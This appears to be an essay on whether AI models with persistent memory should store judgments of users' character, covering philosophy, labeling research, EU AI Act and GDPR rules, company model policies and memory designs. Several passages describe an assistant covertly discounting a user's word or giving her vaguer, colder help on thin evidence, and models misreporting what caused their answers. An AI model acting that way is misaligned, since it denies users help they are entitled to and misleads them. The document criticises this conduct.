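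The company can also apply a higher standard of evidence without settling any of these disputes. Ma and Valton imagine a medical program that is 75% sure that one patient has flu and 75% sure that another has cancer. A review of symptoms may be enough for the first diagnosis, while the second calls for scans and a biopsy. The company could likewise require far more evidence before its memory system records an accusation than before it records a taste in music. Even someone who thinks only evidence should determine belief could accept this rule, because storing an entry is an action the company takes rather than a belief.

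### Holding someone responsible

In his 1962 lecture "Freedom and Resentment", the philosopher P. F. Strawson contrasted two stances we can take towards people. In the participant stance, we expect goodwill from others, resent them when they show none, and feel grateful when they show more than we expected. In the objective stance, we see a person as something to be "managed or handled or cured or trained". Marušić and White extend the contrast to belief and argue that respecting people is partly a matter of how we take account of what they think and say.

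An assistant with a hidden entry about Marta could easily end up managing her. When she says her father has agreed to share his location, it might discount her word and quietly give her a vaguer answer. Marušić and White discuss a scene from *The Talented Mr. Ripley* in which Marge finds evidence that Ripley was involved in her fiancé's disappearance. The fiancé's father dismisses it as "female intuition", although she is right. A stored judgment could similarly lead an assistant to dismiss what Marta says before considering it. If she has often lied, the assistant has some reason to doubt her, but it could ask her a question and give her a chance to answer.

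The contrast also counts against never judging anyone. We don't hold a toddler or a delirious patient responsible, because we don't think they could have known better. If a man admits that he read his daughter's diary and the assistant replies only that parenting is stressful, it treats him as if nobody could expect better of him. Similarly, if Marta asks whether she was wrong to try to read her partner's messages, answering "I can't judge you" would be evasive and a little condescending.

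The assistant could tell her that she was wrong and why, and she could dispute its reasons. It would be judging what she did, which doesn't require a stored conclusion about what she is like. Strawson's contrast therefore supports frankness in the conversation more than storing judgments of her character.

It is also doubtful whether an assistant can take the participant stance. Resentment and gratitude belong to relationships in which each person has something at stake, and an assistant may have nothing at stake. If so, an assistant that labels Marta would be blaming her outside any relationship in which she could apologize or make amends.

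### Reform, forgiveness and forgetting

People also change, so an accurate judgment may be out of date by the time it matters. Basu (2022) argues in *The Importance of Forgetting* that we sometimes have a moral duty to forget things about each other. She thinks our identities consist partly of the stories we and others tell about us, so people who cling to an old story can make it harder for us to become someone else. She writes that her parents would wrong her if they still thought of her in terms of the future they had imagined before she came out.

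She distinguishes three kinds of forgetting, each of which has a rough equivalent in an assistant's memory:

| Kind of forgetting | What it involves | An equivalent for Marta's March request |
|---|---|---|
| No-trace forgetting | Every record disappears | Delete the entry and anything the system derived from it |
| Archival forgetting | The memory fades but is still recoverable | Keep the entry out of ordinary conversations, but let her look it up |
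| Siloing | A barrier keeps the memory away from other thoughts | Use the entry only when she asks about a partner's private messages |

Early American juvenile courts aimed for the first kind by destroying records so that a childhood offense wouldn't limit someone's adult life. Basu describes how states weakened these protections in the 1980s and 1990s, during a panic about young "superpredators", an idea she calls a racist myth. Courts now often share the records with schools and social services, which have their own rules, so one agency can erase its copy while another keeps the information. Similarly, once an AI memory system has used one entry to write others, deleting the original can leave its information in the rest.

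Forgiving someone rarely requires completely forgetting what they did, but Basu argues that you can't fully forgive them while it is still at the front of your mind. She mentions a patient with an exceptionally complete memory who finds it harder to forgive because he can't forget what people did. An assistant that receives the March entry before every answer is in a similar position.

However, Marta wronged her partner by trying to read his messages, so he is the one who can forgive her, not the assistant. Deleting the assistant's record wouldn't amount to forgiveness and might make it easier for her to try again. Basu accepts that forgetting a truly atrocious crime can add to the insult, and that other considerations can override the duty to forget. Victims may also need the assistant to remember. A woman who has told it about her husband's violence might want it to remember those conversations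 when he promises, months later, that he has changed.

Forgetting what someone has done would sometimes be reckless. Suppose a man threatened his former wife last week and now says he has calmed down and needs her new address. A week is too short to show that he has reformed, and the threat bears directly on his request. Neither reason would apply if he had made the threat ten years ago and now wanted help with a tax return.

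Keeping a record doesn't require constantly using it. *Political Forgetting* (2026) describes how societies sometimes try to forget parts of a recent conflict, and defines this forgetting as a coordinated reduction in the prominence of certain issues. An assistant could treat the man's threat similarly, by using the record only for requests about his former wife.

### Whether labels make themselves true

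The argument from change would be stronger if labeling people made them less likely to reform. In the 1960s, the psychologists Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson told teachers at a California elementary school that certain pupils would soon make unusual progress. They had chosen these pupils at random, but the youngest of them gained more on an intelligence test that year than their classmates. Critics disputed the measurements. Later reviews concluded that such effects are real but usually small, and that teachers' expectations predict results mostly because they are accurate.

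Criminal convictions seem to have much larger effects. Ted Chiricos and colleagues studied nearly 96,000 people in Florida, where judges can put someone on probation without formally convicting them. Those who were convicted were more likely to reoffend within two years. Judges may have been lenient with people who were already less likely to reoffend, and the researchers could only partly correct for this.

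Michael Mueller-Smith and Kevin Schnepel largely avoided this problem by studying defendants in Harris County, Texas. Abrupt changes there gave similar first-time felony defendants very different chances of avoiding a conviction, depending on when their cases came up. Avoiding a conviction cut reoffending by about half over ten years and substantially increased employment.

A criminal conviction is public, and employers and landlords act on it. An entry in an assistant's memory probably has a much smaller effect because it changes only how the assistant treats the user, unless the company shares the entry or the user reads and believes it. The effect also depends on how much of the user's life relies on the assistant. A label that spoils someone's job applications for several years could affect them in some of the same ways as a conviction.

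### Barristers, doctors, librarians, bankers and friends

Whether a judgment is appropriate also depends on the role of whoever makes it. The former trial lawyer who tested Claude with a letter about a dentist's appointment proposes that AI follow a version of the cab-rank rule. Barristers, the lawyers who argue cases in English courts, must accept any case within their competence if they are available and the fee is proper, just as a taxi driver at the front of a rank must take the next passenger. She once helped a sex offender get off the register when his time on it was up, because he had a right to that and she had no right to refuse. She wants AI assistants to give everyone the best help they can, however unpopular the person.

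The cab-rank rule doesn't require a barrister to think well of her client. The lawyer distinguishes between judgments that improve her advice and judgments that make it worse. A man who shows no remorse for assaulting his wife needs an especially clear warning about missing a hearing, because the court will probably dislike him already, but noticing his lack of remorse could also lead a lawyer to write him a careless letter, which would be a bad response. The rule is therefore an argument against giving some people worse help, and it counts against stored judgments only to the extent that they cause that.

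The comparison with barristers also has limits. In court, the other side has its own lawyer, and a judge can stop either lawyer from going too far. Nobody represents Marta's father when she asks an assistant about tracking his phone. A barrister may not help a client commit a new crime, either. The rule works well for requests like help with a tenancy dispute, but an assistant should be free to refuse a dangerous request, whoever makes it.

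A doctor treats a drunk driver as carefully as the person he hit. She may record how much he drinks, because it affects his treatment, but calling him reckless in his record would add nothing useful. Librarians don't ask whether a reader is a good person, and many libraries delete borrowing records once books are returned. Lenders come closer to judging character, which is traditionally one of the things they consider before making a loan. In practice, they mostly look at whether someone repays debts, which is a much narrower trait than honesty.

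Friends judge us more broadly, and it would be strange if they had no opinion of us. But we know our friends as well as they know us, we can argue with them, and they can see us change.

Someone may ask an assistant about a rash, a loan, a novel and a marriage in a single day. Basu uses the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity, which holds that each setting has its own norms about what people may reveal. Your doctor should know about the rash on your thigh, but shouldn't discuss it loudly when she meets you in a store. A general judgment of character crosses these boundaries. For example, an assistant might conclude from a user's account of his marriage that he is unreliable, then use that judgment when he asks about a loan, even though a banker wouldn't normally know about his marriage.

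The comparison therefore supports keeping an assistant's judgments from one role separate from its other roles more than it supports choosing one role for everything. A user who asks the assistant to remember his faults when giving personal advice hasn't agreed to let them affect its help with his mortgage.

### What people will confide

Some people find it easier to talk to a machine because they don't expect it to judge them. The psychologist Gale Lucas and colleagues had people answer personal questions from an animated interviewer. Those who believed a computer controlled it reported less fear of revealing things about themselves than those who believed a person did, and observers rated them as more willing to talk openly. An assistant could lose this advantage if people knew it was forming lasting opinions of them.

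There is also evidence that people avoid even lawful activities when they think someone may be watching, which lawyers call a chilling effect. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that traffic to Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism dropped after newspapers revealed the extent of American internet surveillance in June 2013, and that the longer-term trend also worsened. The timing is hard to explain otherwise, though it doesn't prove why any particular reader stayed away.

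If people feared an assistant, they would probably avoid some of the most important conversations with it. A man frightened by his own temper might stop asking how to control it, which would be bad for his family as well as for him. But it would be a benefit if the same fear made a stalker hesitate before asking for help with stalking.

These concerns apply to records of what users say as well as to judgments of their character. A dated record of the man's confession could worry him as much as the word "violent", especially if he thought the police might read it. The Wikipedia readers presumably feared investigation more than a low opinion of their morals. To preserve candor, a company would have to limit what it keeps and who can see it, as well as how the system may describe users.

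### An opinion from a system with a billion users

If one of Marta's friends thinks she is controlling, Marta can turn to others who don't. She would find it harder to avoid the opinion of an assistant that she uses for her job, her health and her family's paperwork. She could switch to a competitor, but she would lose anything useful the first assistant remembered.

Marta may not even know that the assistant has an opinion of her. *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice* argues that people subject to profiling routinely lack what they need to make sense of their experiences, an unfair disadvantage known as hermeneutical injustice. When Marta gets a curt answer, she can't tell whether the cause is her wording, ordinary variation between answers, or something she asked two years ago. Comparing answers with a friend wouldn't settle it, because the friend's assistant has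 a different memory.

Showing her the entry would help, but some users might believe it too readily. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI, describes users who asked whether they were selfish, wrong or pathetic and consistently accepted the answers. One said, "you're better at the moral math". Many made major decisions about confronting relatives or cutting off contact based on the AI's moral verdicts. These are troubling cases and don't show how most people respond. Still, someone this deferential who found "User is controlling" on a memory page might accept it as true of herself.

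A user can't object to a judgment of her character that she never sees, but if the system shows it to her, she may accept it when she ought to object. Showing her a dated note of what she asked in March would be safer, because she could draw her own conclusions about her character from it.

### Favorable judgments

Favorable judgments can wrong people too. Schroeder gives the example of Phyllis, who assumes that her Asian neighbor is good at math. The belief is flattering, but if it is false, he has to live with a stereotype unrelated to anything he has done. Similarly, an assistant that has stored a woman's character as "devoted mother" might interpret her questions about a demanding job as worries about her children.

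A more serious danger is that a good opinion of the user will excuse misconduct. *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models* (2026) tested two models on conversations that each gave the user one of twenty roles. The models' wrongness ratings for certain acts varied systematically with the role. The researchers don't claim that their findings hold for all roles or models, and they didn't test stored praise. But the results suggest that information about a user can affect how a model morally assesses the same act.

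Suppose an assistant has recorded that a charity's director is selfless, and she asks how to pay this month's wages with money that donors gave for a children's clinic. The assistant might treat this as a well-meant shortcut and help with the accounts, although it would have warned a stranger that this could be illegal. The donors would have the most obvious complaint, but the director would also have reason to object, because she needed the warning as much as a stranger would.

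People also don't usually want this kind of leniency from those who think well of them. Enoch and Spectre point out that an innocent man whose friend hears damaging evidence about him typically wants the friend to look hard at the evidence and see that he did nothing shameful, rather than ignore it out of loyalty. An assistant would likewise show the director more respect by examining her plan than by trusting her reputation.

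Perhaps an assistant ought to hold a few favorable beliefs about users. Ma and Valton suggest that a therapy program might owe a patient with low self-esteem the belief that he can get better and live a happy life, even without evidence for it. That seems right when the belief leads only to encouragement. But if he has been violent towards his wife, the belief that he can change is no reason to assume that he already has, or to help him find out where she is living.

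## Rules and designs that limit or replace character judgments

The European Union drafted most of its AI Act before assistants had persistent memory, but two of the Act's bans come close to describing a system that stores "User is controlling". These bans, on social scoring and on predicting crimes from people's personalities, have applied since 2 February 2025. European data protection law gives Marta further rights over such an entry, and AI companies have written their own rules.

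### The EU's ban on social scoring

Article 5(1)(c) of the Act bans a practice that meets three conditions:

- Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system evaluates or classifies people over a period of time, based on their social behavior or on their personal or personality characteristics, including inferred and predicted ones.
- The resulting score leads to worse treatment, which either occurs in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or is unjustified or disproportionate to what the person did.

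The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission reads each condition. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority.

Marta's entry could well meet the condition about evaluation. On the Commission's reading, a score can be a number, a ranking or a label, and personality characteristics can include an AI system's own judgments. A one-off rating in a single setting isn't enough. That might exclude an entry based only on the March conversation, but probably not one that the system kept revising until November.

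Treatment can count as worse even if it causes no damage. The Commission's example is singling people out for extra inspections. Asking Marta to prove that her father has agreed, when other users only have to say so, would presumably count too.

The hardest question is whether the contexts are unrelated. The Commission looks at whether the data has an apparent connection to the purpose of the evaluation, and notes that unrelated uses usually go against people's reasonable expectations. Its examples include a welfare agency that estimates fraud from people's behavior on social platforms, and an insurer that sets life insurance premiums using irrelevant spending data from a bank. By that standard, a breakup and a tenancy dispute look unrelated, even if a company argues that everything Marta types to its assistant belongs to one context.

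Even if they were related, the treatment could still be disproportionate. The Commission imagines a city that withdraws benefits from residents with low trustworthiness ratings, which are based partly on late library returns. Giving a user worse help for years after one bad request is a milder example of disproportionate treatment.

The Commission says the ban still allows online platforms to profile users for safety reasons if the data is relevant and the treatment isn't out of proportion to the user's misbehavior. A note about a man's threats against his manager should therefore be lawful under this article if it is used only when he asks about her or her workplace. A label that affects all his conversations is much harder to defend. This legal distinction is close to the one between a risk score and a character judgment, because both depend on whether a conclusion spreads to unrelated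 parts of someone's life.

Favorable judgments can also fall under the ban, since treating some people better can mean treating others worse. But the Commission has no objection to a shop that gives reliable customers faster refunds, as long as everyone else can still use the standard process.

If regulators investigate, the company has to show that its data was relevant and its treatment of users proportionate. The EU's AI Office supervises assistants whose provider also built the underlying model, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary of recent changes to the Act, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Breaking an Article 5 ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But someone has to discover the practice first, and Marta may notice only that an answer is slightly colder.

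The changes that Cuatrecasas summarizes became law in July 2026. They add two bans to Article 5, one on AI systems that make nonconsensual sexual images of identifiable people and one on those that make child sexual abuse material. Both bans have applied since 2 December, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). Cuatrecasas lists no change to the bans on social scoring and crime prediction.

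### Predicting crimes from personality

Article 5(1)(d) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling them or assessing their personality traits. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their reliability or behavior. The principle behind the ban is that we should judge people on what they have done, not on what an AI system predicts from their characteristics.

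The word "solely" narrows the ban considerably. The ban doesn't apply when an AI system supports a person's assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a crime. The Commission gives the example of a judge who uses a risk tool when deciding whether to detain someone accused of a serious offense, so a European court could still use something like COMPAS. The Act classifies these tools as high-risk, so they must meet requirements such as competent human oversight, but the July changes postponed those requirements from August 2026 to December 2027.

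Most of what an AI company does with its users also falls outside the ban because the Commission applies it to private companies mainly when they exercise public powers, work on behalf of the police, or have a legal duty to assess the risk of particular crimes, as banks do with money laundering. A company that profiles customers for ordinary business and safety purposes is outside the ban if it isn't trying to predict a specific crime.

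As a result, a company that stores "User is dangerous" seems less likely to fall under the ban than one that estimates the risk of a specific crime, although the label would probably do more damage. The ban on social scoring partly makes up for this, because a vague label is more likely to spread.

Referrals to the police are harder to classify. OpenAI makes them to prevent crimes, not just to protect its business. But staff review the cases, and an explicit threat is a fact they can verify. A company would have a much weaker defense if it reported someone only because its system had concluded from his manner that he was violent.

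### The right to see and challenge an entry

If Marta lives in Spain, she can ask the company for a copy of her personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The company normally has a month to reply.

A company's note that "User is controlling" may be the user's personal data even though it is the company's opinion. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on a similar question in 2017, after Peter Nowak, an Irish trainee accountant, failed an exam and wanted to see his marked paper. The court held that both his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data, because opinions and assessments can be information about a person.

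Getting an opinion corrected is harder than getting to see it. In Nowak's case, the court said that the right to correct inaccurate data doesn't let candidates correct their wrong answers after an exam. If the company recorded that Marta asked about her partner's messages in April when she asked in March, she can have the date changed. But if she disputes a record that she is controlling, the company could reply that its system did reach that conclusion. The GDPR also lets people complete a record by adding a statement, so she could at least add that she was going through a breakup.

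She can also ask the company to delete the entry, for instance because it no longer needs the information. But the right to deletion has exceptions, and she may have to argue about whether the company's interest in safety outweighs her objection. She would win that argument more easily over the word "controlling" than over a recent threat.

The right to human review is narrow. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a company makes solely by automated means and that have legal or similarly significant effects. When such a decision is allowed because of a contract or the person's consent, the person can still give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to review it. Closing an account that contains ten years of work might be significant enough. One cold answer about a tenancy dispute almost certainly isn't, and it is unclear whether 300 cold answers would be.

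The Court of Justice extended this protection to some scores in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score, the agency described its method in general terms but kept the details secret. It argued that only the lender had made a decision.

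The court disagreed and held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it. Otherwise, nobody would be fully answerable to the applicant, since the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA hadn't refused the loan.

The same reasoning could apply to an assistant's label. If a landlord bought access to "User is controlling" and turned Marta away because of it, the AI company couldn't easily blame the landlord. The ruling also gives companies a reason to make sure human reviewers do more than approve the system's output.

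These rights may change. The Commission has proposed letting companies refuse excessive access requests or charge a reasonable fee for them, according to Arendt's *EU Commission unveils Digital Omnibus*. The Commission also proposed changing Article 22, but a draft circulating among EU governments in early 2026 seemed to drop that change, according to the digital rights network EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

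American law is patchier. In California, personal information includes inferences that a company draws to build a profile of someone's characteristics, predispositions or behavior, so residents can ask to see them. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law from 1970, regulates reports about a person's "character, general reputation, personal characteristics, or mode of living" when others use them to decide on credit, insurance or jobs. People can dispute what such reports contain, and the companies that produce them must leave out most negative information after seven years. The law generally doesn't cover a company that keeps its conclusions about Marta to itself, but it might cover one that sold them to employers.

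### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models increasingly need to understand people's intentions and values, because instructions can't cover every situation. A new subsection, "Consider context carefully", covers what models should learn from conversations, memories and other evidence, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

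Several rules in OpenAI's Model Spec would help Marta. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, reports that a model should not use context "merely because it is available", and should weigh the benefit against the risk that the information is outdated or misread. It shouldn't treat a one-off request as a lasting preference unless the user says so. It should also distinguish what the user said from what it inferred. Marta said that she wanted to read her partner's messages, but the model would be inferring that she is "controlling".

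When a user's intention is unclear and the matter is sensitive or costly, the model should state its assumption or ask. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent that automatically pays bills checks with the user when a supplier's bank details have changed. Asking Marta whether her father has agreed would follow the same rule.

But a suspicion isn't a preference, so a model could avoid concluding that Marta always wants to read other people's messages and still treat her with more suspicion. The rule about inferences protects her more, as does another rule Cornelißen describes, under which a model should answer questions about its use of context fully and accurately. Marta could ask why the model asked for proof of her father's consent. The answer would be useful only if it correctly identified which entry had affected the model, and language models are sometimes wrong about what caused their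 answers. OpenAI also acknowledges that the models people use today "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". OpenAI's example is a user who may regret an angry email. The model can raise this possibility, but shouldn't act as if the user had already changed their mind. The passage is about users' wishes, but the same objection applies to a private judgment of their character, because in both cases the model replaces what the user has said with its own prediction.

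Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes how Claude should behave and why. The January 2026 version suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send a given message and asking which response would be best for the whole group. Claude should refuse some dangerous requests even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. It can help with other requests even if most senders have bad intentions, because the possible harm is small. The constitution also lists assuming bad intent on thin evidence as a form of excessive caution.

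This works like the earlier rule about when a suspicion justifies action, but it applies to a message rather than a person. Most people who ask how to share an elderly father's location are worried about him, so even without knowing anything about Marta, Claude should explain how to do it with his agreement.

Memory makes the exercise more difficult. If Claude can see the March request, the group shrinks to people who ask about a father's phone and once tried to read a partner's messages. Adding the thriller shrinks it again. Each detail makes the group more like Marta but leaves less evidence about what its members tend to do, so a model has to guess more. With enough details, the group contains only her, and the exercise becomes a judgment of one person.

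A user's stated purpose can still change whether Claude should help. In the constitution's example, Claude should help a user reset the password to a bank account, but not if the user says he wants to get into his grandmother's account to steal her money. Claude should refuse because the user has stated a plan, which is much better evidence than a trait.

Mowshowitz contrasts the Model Spec's principles and rules with the constitution's emphasis on Claude's own character and virtue. Outsiders can test fairly easily whether a system follows a rule such as "don't store moral traits", while a request for good judgment leaves more to the model and is harder to check. But a rule might not cover a case its writers didn't foresee, such as an event record that the model treats as an insult.

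OpenAI and Anthropic have both allowed precautions to continue after a conversation ends. OpenAI does this with temporary safety summaries. Anthropic said in an earlier version of its usage policy that it might warn users who broke its rules, adjust the safety settings of their product or suspend their access. Adjusted settings can affect a user's later conversations on any topic, so a company should tell the user about them and say when they will end.

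### Anthropic's ban on abusing its models

Since 12 November 2026, Anthropic has also banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. Business Standard reported in October that the ban is for extreme cases and doesn't cover ordinary frustration, dark themes in fiction, or research. The company says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status.

The ban applies to cruel behavior, although the word "cruel" can make it look like the company is judging its users' character. To enforce it, a reviewer has to establish what the user did, how long it went on, and whether there was a reason for it, such as testing the model or writing a violent scene. The reviewer doesn't need to decide whether the user is a cruel person. How he treats other people doesn't determine whether he broke the rule, so he could break it despite being gentle with everyone he knows,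 or comply by being polite to Claude while terrorizing his family.

The word "sustained" in the rule means that Anthropic needs a record of more than one message. The record can be a list of dated conversations, and it is no longer needed after Anthropic has decided on a penalty and heard any appeal. Also storing "User is cruel" would be a character judgment, and if it made Claude less helpful with the user's tax return, it would add a second punishment that the rule doesn't include.

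### Five designs compared

A company that wants to prevent harm without judging its users' character has several options. They differ in what the system stores and for how long, who can see it, and how a user can challenge it.

| Design | What it stores | For how long | Who sees it | How a user contests it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expiring event records | Dated notes of what the user said or did | Weeks or years, depending on how serious the event was | The user and the model | Corrects the facts or adds context |
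| Notes for serious risks only | Facts relevant to violence, suicide or self-harm | A short, fixed period | The model and, if necessary, trained staff | Asks the company, if he knows about the note |
| Verified credentials | Identity, employer or license | Until the credential lapses | The company or a checking service | Sends better documents |
| Graduated sanctions | The violation, the evidence and the penalty | Until the penalty and any probation end | The user and reviewers | Appeals to a person |
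| No memory across conversations | Nothing for the model to use later | One conversation | Nobody, later on | Has nothing to contest |

A company can combine several of these, and most already do. Each would treat Marta differently, and each has a cost.

### Event records that expire

If notes about minor misconduct last six months, the system deletes the note about Marta's March request in September, and the model answers her November question as it would anyone's. If they last a year, the model can still see the note in November and might be a little firmer about her father's agreement. Either way, she can read the note while it exists and add that she was going through a breakup.

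Under British law, most convictions become "spent" after a certain time, which means that people usually don't have to tell employers about them. Certain jobs, such as work with children, require fuller disclosure. The period is longer for more serious sentences, and some sentences never become spent. An assistant could likewise keep a record of a death threat for longer than a record of a request to read someone else's messages.

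Expiry also helps keep records from growing until almost everyone looks suspicious. Suppose a crime novelist triggers a note every two months and each note lasts six months. She will have about three active notes whether she has used the assistant for one year or ten. Without expiry, she would have 60 after ten years.

The drawback of expiry is that patient wrongdoers can wait. A man who wants to find his former wife can ask an alarming question, let the note expire and try again. A company could restart the expiry period after each new event, but then the novelist's old notes would never expire. Keeping notes about serious events for longer is a better answer, although it also prolongs the harm when such a note is wrong. When a note expires, anything the system has derived from it must expire too.

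### Notes for serious risks only

OpenAI's safety summaries have a narrower design that keeps and uses notes only for serious risks. Marta's March request probably wouldn't produce a note, because reading someone's messages violates their privacy but isn't violent. If she had written that she would get revenge on her partner for leaving, that might have produced one. Even if it did, the model should ignore the note when she asks about her father.

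The main weakness of this design is that the boundary of "serious" is hard to set. Covert monitoring often accompanies domestic violence, so a company that leaves it out will fail to protect some partners, but if the company includes it, people like Marta will get notes. A company can also widen the category a little after every scandal until it covers almost any unpleasant remark.

A second difficulty is whether to show users the notes about them. Users can correct the notes only if they can see them, but someone planning an attack could then reword his requests until no note appears. Banks face a similar problem when they report suspected money laundering, and many countries forbid them to tip off the customer. An AI company could delay showing a note while there is a real danger, and have someone independent check a sample of the hidden notes. It has much less reason to hide a note that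 affects only the tone of an answer.

Visible notes can endanger people who live with an abuser, so a company might need to hide some notes or protect them with a separate password.

### Credentials instead of guesses about intent

Some requests are harmless from one person and dangerous from another. Wybitul (2025) argues in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* that chat history is a poor way to tell these people apart, because a user can make up whatever story will get the request approved. He proposes checking facts that are harder to fake, such as identity, an institutional affiliation or an official certificate.

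In his proposal, experts sort sensitive subjects into categories by risk, and the company chooses a check for each. Most subjects would stay open to everyone. In biology, anyone could get basic information, moderately risky material would require proof of identity, and the riskiest would require a certificate in biosafety. When a model's answer falls into a restricted category, the system looks up whether the user has passed the check. If not, it can refuse and explain which check is necessary. When the classification is uncertain, it can instead allow the answer with closer monitoring.

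This also makes it harder to get help with a harmful project by splitting it into innocent-looking questions. The system refuses each restricted question by default, so it doesn't have to detect how the questions fit together.

Wybitul estimates that even a very badly designed system, one that required verification for every question about pathogens, would affect only about 0.85% of queries. An existing safety filter he cites wrongly refuses around 0.5%. A company could also begin by offering verification only for requests it would otherwise refuse. Legitimate users would then gain an option without losing anything, as long as the checks were strict enough to keep out nearly all the people who mean harm. Nobody had tested this proposal when he published it. His preferred technical design, which would concentrate each kind of restricted knowledge in its own part of the model, was also only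 theoretical.

OpenAI began using a version of the idea for computer security in February 2026. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes an "identity and trust-based" pilot that gives defenders easier access to capabilities that could also help attackers. A request to find weaknesses in code could come from someone who has to fix them or someone who wants to exploit them, and earlier restrictions had often hindered honest work. Teams that needed still more capable or permissive models could apply to an invitation-only program. People with trusted access still have to follow the usual rules.

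"Trust" here seems closer to a bank's trust in a customer than to trust between friends. OpenAI offered $10 million in credits, particularly for teams with a proven record of finding and fixing weaknesses in important software. Such a record is evidence of competence and past conduct in the same field. The company can give a penetration tester more access, or withdraw it if she misuses it, without judging whether she is a good person.

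Credentials would not help Marta much. Her nursing job is irrelevant to her father's phone, and no institution certifies that someone is writing a first novel or is worried about a parent. For her November request, the most useful evidence would be her father's agreement, which ordinary location sharing already requires him to give on his own phone. An assistant that explains only methods requiring his agreement protects him without checking who she is, unless she can unlock his phone and accept for him.

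Checking credentials excludes some people who have done nothing wrong. A self-taught security researcher may have no employer to vouch for her, and a scientist may live in a country that doesn't issue the right certificate. Wybitul suggests letting staff approve such people by hand. This would help, but it is slow, and staff would again be relying on personal impressions. Credentials are also weak evidence of intentions, since a licensed expert can intend harm.

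Identity checks can cost less than $2 per user, but they also reduce privacy by linking a real name to what someone asks. Wybitul accepts that this creates a risk of surveillance and leaks. In October 2025, the chat platform Discord disclosed that a breach at an outside company might have exposed photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents, many of which they had sent in to prove their age. If a company kept only the result of each check, a breach would expose less.

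### Graduated sanctions with appeal

A company can penalize users for breaking its rules instead of predicting what they will do. It might begin with a warning, then restrict a feature, then suspend the account, and close it only after repeated or very serious violations. Marta's March request would lead to a refusal and perhaps a warning. The warning would have lapsed by November, and even an active one would not affect her question about her father, because asking it breaks no rule.

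The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to suspend people who frequently post clearly illegal content, but only for a reasonable period and after a warning. Platforms must consider the number of illegal posts, their share of everything the person posted, how serious they were and, where possible, what the person intended. An AI company could apply the same tests to private conversations. Considering the share would help people who use an assistant all day, since five bad requests among 10,000 are less concerning than five among six. The company could also consider what a user intended without judging the user's character.

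An appeal would have helped the father whose account Google closed over photos meant for a doctor only if the reviewer had been willing to consider new evidence. A fair procedure would tell users which conversation led to the penalty, let them explain, and assign the appeal to someone who wasn't involved in the original decision. It would also let users retrieve their files during the dispute, except any that were illegal.

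A good appeals process is expensive and requires reviewers to read private conversations. Sanctions also come after the act, which is too late for some harms. A user who describes a plan to attack a school should not get two warnings first, so explicit threats have to bypass the early steps. Keeping banned users from opening new accounts requires identifying people, which brings back the problems of identity checks.

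### No memory across conversations

The simplest way to avoid a lasting judgment of Marta is to give the model nothing from March. It would then answer her November question as it would anyone else's, and no background process could label her "controlling" because of her mistake during the breakup.

Under the same design, the AI system would not be any more cautious when the man who threatened his manager on Monday asked about the staff entrance on Thursday. A pharmacist would also have to explain her work every time, and a woman would have to describe her husband's violence again whenever she needed advice, which is a serious drawback for people who find it painful to tell the story.

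A company could let users turn memory on or off. This works well for preferences and personal advice but badly for safety, because someone planning harm would turn it off. If the company keeps safety notes even when memory is off, it should say so next to the switch, since users will reasonably assume that the assistant starts each conversation afresh.

A company may keep logs even if its assistant has no memory. Staff could then investigate a threat or answer a court order, while the model helping someone with a tenancy dispute would have no access to the logs. This separation protects users from a prejudiced assistant, but not from a company that reads its logs too freely or keeps them too long.
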